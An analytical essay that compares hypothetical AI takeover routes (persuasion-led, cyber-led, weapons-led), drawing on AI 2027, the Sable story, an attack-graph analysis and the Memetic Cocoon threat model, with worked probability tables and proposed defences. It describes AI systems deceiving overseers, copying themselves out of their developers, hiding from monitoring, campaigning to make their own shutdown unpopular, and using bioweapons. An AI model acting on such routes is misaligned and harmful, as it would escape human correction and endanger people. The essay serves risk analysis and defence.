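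In an October 2026 essay, Linch gives more weight to the lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, drawing attention and starting movements, which the experiments barely test. In a later essay, Linch observes that software engineers took up AI very quickly once it could do much of their work, whereas people in persuasion-heavy industries use it about as much as other office workers do. If AI were already as good as these professionals at most of their tasks, one would expect them to use it more.

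This is reasonable evidence about ability, but firms can be slow to adopt something that works, as Steckler found the American military to be. Slow adoption would not protect anyone from an AI acting on its own, because it would not need a firm to adopt it first. Linch also notes that published experiments lag behind the newest models, so they may understate what current models could do.

An AI has the least trouble getting attention when people come to it themselves. Many people already ask an assistant about their work, health and relationships every day, and the staff of AI companies talk to their own systems for hours. An AI with access to such people might do far better than the campaign chatbots, and the election results and influence operations provide little evidence of how it would fare.

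### Loyalty and organisation

If an AI needs someone to keep a warehouse open for two years, an ally who acts only once is of limited use. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects faded over time, which suggests that a single conversation will not produce such lasting commitment. They did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

Experiments with AI companions are more relevant to enlisting people. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes AISI research in which people talked to AI systems over a longer period. Some came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, a pattern Gausen compares to addiction. People became most attached to systems that sought a relationship moderately, and less attached to more insistent ones. These studies measured whether people wanted to return to a chatbot,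 not whether they would take a risk on its behalf.

Some ChatGPT users were attached enough to GPT-4o to campaign for it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, so users' loyalty had helped keep it running for about half a year. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o directed the campaign, and its supporters mostly did things that took little effort or risk, such as posting messages and threatening to cancel subscriptions. They also wanted to keep using the model themselves, and might have been less supportive if it had asked them to break the law.

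Loyal individuals only form an organisation if they do different jobs, depend on one another, replace people who leave and keep going when a plan fails. The guests in San Francisco went home after the party, and a worker on RentAHuman has no further duty to the agent once paid. Taking over a company such as Uber, whose software already directs its drivers, might be easier for an AI than creating an organisation from strangers.

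The lack of examples is only weak evidence that AI systems could not build an organisation. Agents that can manage a long project without much help are new, and few people have asked them to build one. The AI Village agents of 2025 needed a human to host one party. Nobody has yet published a test in which a 2026 model has to recruit volunteers for a harmless cause and keep them for a year.

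## Persuasion-led, cyber-led and weapons-led takeover scenarios compared

No AI system has built a lasting organisation of human helpers, so accounts of a complete takeover are hypothetical. Several writers have imagined one in detail, and their scenarios differ in which step decides the outcome. That step is winning people's cooperation in a persuasion-led scenario, taking control of computer systems in a cyber-led one, and using armed or biological force in a weapons-led one. Nearly every scenario includes some of each.

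### What a scenario can show

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell the story of an American company whose AI systems end up killing nearly everyone. They wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and when they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player typically decides the actions of a government, company or AI system. They compare the project to the American military's war games about Taiwan, and say that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed.

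Concrete detail exposes steps that a general argument can skip. A scenario in which an AI takes control of an army, for example, has to specify who signs the order. In *AI 2027*, much depends on a 6–4 vote by a committee of company managers and officials to keep using Agent-4, which the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them. By then the AI has deceived its overseers about its research, but it has not lobbied anyone. The company's leaders fear losing their lead over China, so the plot depends on a race between two countries at least as much as on the AI's persuasiveness. In a second ending that starts from the same decision, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

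A scenario gives very little idea of how likely its events are. If a story depends on ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening, and most stories include far more than ten. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this about the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely, but that the outcome can be easier to predict because many paths lead to it. The book compares this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which almost anyone can predict they will lose even though nobody can predict Stockfish's moves.

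The comparison with chess assumes much of what the story is supposed to illustrate. People know from many games, played from an equal starting position, that Stockfish wins. There is no such record for AI against humanity, and an AI might start from a much weaker position.

Tabletop exercises have the same limitation. Suppose 20 of 25 exercises ended in a takeover. This could mean that takeover is likely, that the rules made it easy, or that the players expected it. Running the exercise another hundred times with similar players would not show which explanation is right.

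A writer's past forecasts are somewhat better evidence. One of the *AI 2027* writers published a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That is a reason to take the writer's view of the technology seriously, but it is not evidence of how officials would treat a deceptive AI. The writers say their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than after that.

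### Stories in which persuasion supplies access or labour

In the *AI 2027* ending where the company keeps racing, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which assists members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. Most of them talk to it for hours every day. It gives excellent advice, trades favours between politicians and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries bring AI into their armed forces and build robot factories, where workers follow the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The two systems then arrange a sham peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor. In mid-2030, the successor kills most people with a dozen biological weapons and sends drones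 after the survivors.

In *AI 2027*, persuasion gives the AI access and weapons finish the takeover. Gaining access does not take superhuman skill. *AI 2027* says its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and a short summary of the scenario adds that humans wanted to deploy the AI widely anyway. The scenario gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. The robot factories and new weapons came later, so a government that waited for signs of a weapon would have waited too long.

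*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that *AI 2027* gives AI superpowers to only one side, and argues that deaths from biological weapons would be far from certain if defenders had such powers too. Better medicine alone would probably not save the people in the story, because by 2030 the AI also has drones and control of the government. The objection is much stronger if people still have capable AI systems that are loyal to them, but *AI 2027* assumes they do not.

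Yudkowsky and Soares give human helpers a wider range of jobs. Their AI, Sable, copies itself out of the company that made it and gets access to 2,000 chips through some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail. It befriends isolated people, poses as a freelancer in video interviews, bribes researchers and uses a human intermediary to put robots in a remote barn. It then designs a virus, which escapes from a virology institute in San Francisco. A researcher there says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested.

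The virus feels like a mild cold but gives people up to a dozen kinds of cancer about a month later. Each patient needs an individual cure, and a smaller version of Sable can design one in an hour, so people devote every suitable chip in the world to running it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended resistance to automation.

The story is weapons-led because the virus is the decisive step, but the virus also secures cooperation that would otherwise take propaganda. People give Sable the world's computers because they need its cures, and they accept robots because there are too few workers. The virus also lets Sable choose whom to save, so it can keep the workers it needs until robots replace them. Before the virus spread, helpers had given Sable money, cover and laboratory work.

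Sable may have so many human helpers partly for storytelling reasons. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the writers wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario because readers would have found a sudden leap to superintelligence less plausible. A superintelligence might need far fewer people than Sable does.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists changes made to the book's story for a 40-minute video. The book's AI, Sable, thinks in strings of numbers and works as one mind across 200,000 chips, while the video's version thinks in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, much like current systems. The document concludes that a dangerous scenario might not need any major breakthrough in design. The video shows that the plot can work without those features,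 but this is limited evidence because a writer who has already chosen the ending can usually find a way to reach it.

*Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) presents takeover as an attack graph rather than a story. Security engineers draw these charts to show an intruder's possible intermediate goals and which of them make others possible. In this graph, an AI starts as an unmonitored copy on its developer's computers and spreads within the company. It then goes online to get money, unpublished research, more computing power and hidden access to infrastructure. Morgan S guesses that an AI without wildly superhuman scientific ability would do best to finish with a pathogen that incapacitates humanity. To make the pathogen, it could either persuade a few carefully chosen people or hack into programmable machinery.

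Persuasion is therefore one of two ways to do one job in the plan, and an AI that could not persuade anyone might still complete it. But the graph omits what happens after the attack, when the AI might still need people to keep it running. In the Sable story, some workers are kept alive for this purpose.

### Stories in which persuasion decides the outcome

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* imagines an AI, nicknamed Toddler Shoggoth, that can run only in a large data centre and would lose much of its ability if it moved. The AI rules out building a drone factory or a biological laboratory because people would notice. Winning over a few executives might split the company, and outsiders could still force a shutdown. The AI therefore decides to make its shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible.

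The AI puts several messages into the same material. Devoted followers respond to the imagery with something like religious feeling. More moderate supporters see it as a metaphor for an economic partnership between people and AI. The most cynical conclude that the AI will win anyway and that they may as well help. People who see through one message also have a reason not to tell those who have not. The movement can therefore contain both believers and opportunists, as many successful human movements have.

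Persuasion is decisive here because the AI could not survive without its supporters. But the essay says little about how the AI would later gain physical power, which would still require loyal officials, hacked systems or robots.

The essay also sets demanding conditions: a long period in which AI can influence people but cannot safely seize anything, a company that tolerates the campaign, and something close to a single dominant AI. If there were many capable systems, at least one would probably try a faster route. The essay scores such conditions from 0 to 10, where 10 most favours the threat. It gives 8 for how unthinkable it would be to shut AI down, but only 2 each for how close the world is to having one dominant system and how much a movement around an AI would protect it. It calls the scores highly subjective, and they seem to date from around the end of 2025.

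Kokotajlo has described a scenario in which no AI has a plan. People give a persuasive tool a creed to spread, and it builds a growing group of dogmatic believers. In an extreme version, some people have a tool persuade them, as a joke, to make as many paperclips as possible, then keep using it so that they never change their minds. Kokotajlo thinks this version is very unrealistic, but he expects many people to use such tools to strengthen beliefs they already hold. He argues that even effects of a few percentage points would matter to society.

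Persuasion alone decides the outcome in this account, but the AI gains no allies because it has no aims for them to advance. Kokotajlo later regretted describing it as a takeover without agency. It is also doubtful that people would end up with bizarre goals, since advocates of paperclips would probably lose to advocates of more attractive ideas. More hard-line versions of existing ideologies seem more likely, as in Barnes's account of closed groups.

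### The three routes side by side

The table compares the routes. Its entries are rough judgements.

| | Persuasion-led | Cyber-led | Weapons-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability required | Winning and keeping trust | Breaking into defended systems and staying hidden | Designing weapons or commanding existing ones |
| Access required | Long private conversations or a mass audience | A network connection, ideally inside an AI company | A laboratory, a factory or military control systems |
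| People involved | A few officials to millions | None to a few | One or two for a pathogen, thousands for robot factories |
| Time needed | Months to decades | Hours to months | Months or years to prepare, days to months to use |
| Warning signs | Growing dependence on one adviser | Strange network traffic, missing computing power | Unusual orders for materials, unexplained illness |
| Reversibility | High until supporters give it hard power | High if people have clean backups | Low for the deaths, uncertain for the loss of control |
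| Most plausible obstacle | Independent advice and shared decisions | Shutting systems down and rebuilding them | Controls on materials, and weapons that need human crews |

Hacking ability is the easiest to measure, because an attack on a test network usually succeeds or fails within hours or days. Yudkowsky and colleagues say Anthropic's Mythos had nation-state-level hacking ability by March 2026. Persuasion can take much longer to test, since it takes a year to find out whether an AI can keep a minister's trust for that long. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in cybersecurity or mathematics. An AI might also do badly in a debating test and still follow the persuasion-led route, because good advice can earn trust without special charm.

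AI companies give a persuasive AI the access it needs by selling its services to customers who include powerful people. These people bring it their problems and explain what worries them. Access to weapons is much rarer, and it can matter more than ability. Morgan S notes that an AI in charge of a large robot army would need to do little more than disable its off switch, while one confined to a closely monitored computer might need to be far more intelligent. The same model could therefore be much more dangerous in one job than in another.

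Involving more people does not always make exposure more likely. A persuasion-led takeover can involve thousands of people but almost no conspirators, because most of them, like Agent-5's users, do not know there is a secret to reveal.

Agent-5 takes about two and a half years to go from its first use inside the company to the deaths of 2030, and Sable takes three years to become superintelligent. Hacking can be far quicker, but none of these scenarios ends with hacking alone. An AI might take over thousands of servers in a night and still be unable to govern a country because, as Steckler objects, most military equipment is guarded, offline and operated by people. Cyber-led takeover becomes more plausible as armies, factories and governments come to run on systems that the AI controls.

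Some warning signs of a persuasion-led takeover can be mistaken for signs that AI is going well. In *AI 2027*, the economy booms, politics becomes friendlier, and each week without disaster makes the remaining sceptics look more foolish. Hacking leaves traces in computer records, but Agent-4, the misaligned AI in that scenario, runs its company's cybersecurity and could hide them. A pathogen that spreads silently might give no warning until it had infected much of the world, though its makers would first have needed equipment and materials, and someone might notice them acquiring these.

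People could reverse a persuasion-led takeover fairly easily at first, by dismissing an official or changing suppliers. Reversing it becomes much harder once the AI's supporters have put it in charge of weapons. After a cyberattack, a company can restore its systems from backups unless the AI has corrupted those too, or has built its own aims into the next model. Deaths from a pandemic are permanent, but an AI that killed a tenth of humanity and then lost its electricity would still have failed to take over.

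These differences affect which defences would work. An AI would find it harder to gain power by persuading officials if they got advice from people and AI systems independent of it, and if no single person could hand over authority. Network isolation and the ability to shut down data centres are more useful against hacking. Tanks that need a crew and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials would obstruct an AI however well it hacked, unless it could also win over the crews or the people doing the checks.

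### A worked example

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the steps before it have succeeded. The example starts with a capable misaligned AI that is trying to take over.

| Step | Persuasion-led route | Chance | Weapons-led route | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI gets months of private contact with senior officials | 80% | The AI gets a copy of itself running unmonitored | 50% |
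| 2 | Enough of them come to rely on its advice | 50% | It designs a pathogen that would work | 40% |
| 3 | They give it authority over armed forces | 30% | A person or a hacked machine makes the pathogen | 40% |
| 4 | Nobody exposes it in time | 50% | Medical defences fail | 50% |
| 5 | Its control becomes permanent | 50% | It keeps running and gains control afterwards | 25% |
| **Whole route** | | **3%** | | **1%** |

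If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.97 × 0.99), or about 4%. Adding a cyber-led route with a 2% chance raises the total to 5.9%. Now suppose that the officials also consult an AI from a rival company, and that the persuasion-led route works only if this AI fails to warn them, which has a 50% chance of happening. That route's chance falls from 3% to 1.5%, and the total for all three falls to 4.4%.

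The routes are unlikely to be fully independent. A failed bribe could get the AI shut down before it tried anything else. If the AI could make only one attempt, its best chance of success would be 3%, through the persuasion-led route, rather than 5.9%.

Persuasion also contributes to the weapons-led route. The 40% in its third step could combine a 25% chance of finding a person to make the pathogen with a 20% chance of hacking a machine to do it, since 1 − (0.75 × 0.8) is 0.4. If nobody could be persuaded, that 40% would fall to 20%, and the chance of the whole route would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

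Estimating each step of such a chain separately can easily lead to errors. By the fourth step of the persuasion-led route, officials already rely on the AI and may ask it whether to believe a warning, so exposure should be less likely than for plots in general. Someone who overlooked this might think that only 20% of plots against a government stay hidden for long enough, and use 20% for that step. That would reduce the route's chance from 3% to 1.2%.

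Published forecasts rest on personal judgement too. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. The essay assigns a probability to each route, using inputs it describes as gut estimates. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. A misaligned AI that had won over only such a leader would face the same obstacle.

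Paul Christiano gives a more alarming estimate for the near future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary of his view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is an estimate of capability, so it is higher than the chance that an AI would try and succeed.

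### Which ability comes first

Linch argues that persuasion should be among the greatest concerns of people in AI safety, many of whom treat it as just one ability among many to track. Linch thinks AI could soon be much more persuasive than the best humans, and that persuasion would then be key to many of the earliest routes to takeover. It could also do catastrophic harm without a takeover. People persuaded of false things might handle the arrival of superhuman AI badly, or settle permanently on preferences they would have rejected after better reflection.

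After METR reported in November 2026 on how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, Linch became somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated AI research. If automated research came first, it could soon improve hacking, weapons design and persuasion together, much as it does in *AI 2027*. Persuasion might still help the AI, but an early takeover would no longer depend on it.

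Linch now also leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority. However, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* notes that strict limits on the computing power used for training could prolong the period in which AI can influence people but cannot seize infrastructure. A persuasive AI would also have a reason to campaign against the limits. Because a pause would delay more powerful systems as well, it would not necessarily increase the total risk, but it would make protection against manipulation more important while it lasted.

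Others expect hacking to become dangerous first. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, argues that AI is improving especially quickly at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. It suggests that this order could help protect against biological weapons, because governments would have to face hard security questions about AI before AI could produce them.

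*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect the same order. Persuading others has long helped people have children, so evolution may have made humans very good at it, but there was little selection for mathematical ability. If so, AI should become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. The writer is unsure of this because language models were already fairly persuasive.

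Events in 2026 fit that order reasonably well. AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI persuasion looked much less impressive outside the laboratory. But even if hacking ability comes first, it may not give an AI a complete route to power. If the systems it can break into do not control enough of the physical world, it will still need people, and modest persuasive ability may be enough.

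Another argument puts military automation first, on the grounds that governments will hand AI a robot army. On that view, an AI would mainly need officials to trust it while they automated their forces. Steckler doubts that this will happen soon, and thinks safety advocates should concentrate on the immediate dangers of poorly controlled military AI, since many of the solutions would also reduce the risk of takeover. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that eight researchers who answered a survey by the research organisation FAR.AI disagreed widely about which persuasion scenarios were riskiest.

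### Mixed routes and the use of labels

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI may escape by hacking or by manipulating its guards, and in Karnofsky's, it pays and threatens people so that it can build weapons. Mixed scenarios like these are more common than pure ones because each ability can make up for a weakness in another. An AI can use stolen money to hire a technician who can open a laboratory door, and a trusted adviser can get an official to approve a connection that a hacker could not have made.

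Some mixed scenarios are hard to divide into an AI and its human allies. If a person and an AI who think very closely together planned a takeover, it might be impossible to say which had persuaded the other. Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue in *Cyborg Takeover* that such people will probably become dangerous before AI alone does. They were surprised that Alpöge and Claude solved the Riemann problem before OpenAI, which had a professional mathematics team and models that mathematicians generally considered stronger at research. They call their essay "paranoid speculation", and one result in mathematics is weak evidence about seizing power.

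Labels are still useful for deciding what to measure. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* treats persuasion as a separate route with its own list of dangerous capabilities, so that people can track how close AI systems are to having them. A test of hacking skill would miss a system that was mediocre at hacking but trusted by many cabinet members. Labels also help identify steps that nothing else can replace. The AI in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* fails if it cannot win supporters, whereas the one in Morgan S's graph can use hacked machinery instead.

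Labelling scenarios as persuasion-led, cyber-led or weapons-led could do harm if the labels determined who watched for each threat. Suppose an AI steals money from a bank, uses some of it to hire a laboratory technician, and has the technician order an unusual set of materials. The bank reports a theft to the police, a colleague of the technician mentions a strange second job to a manager, and the supplier asks a health agency about the order. Each of them sees only a minor irregularity, and somebody would have to compare the three reports to see the plan.
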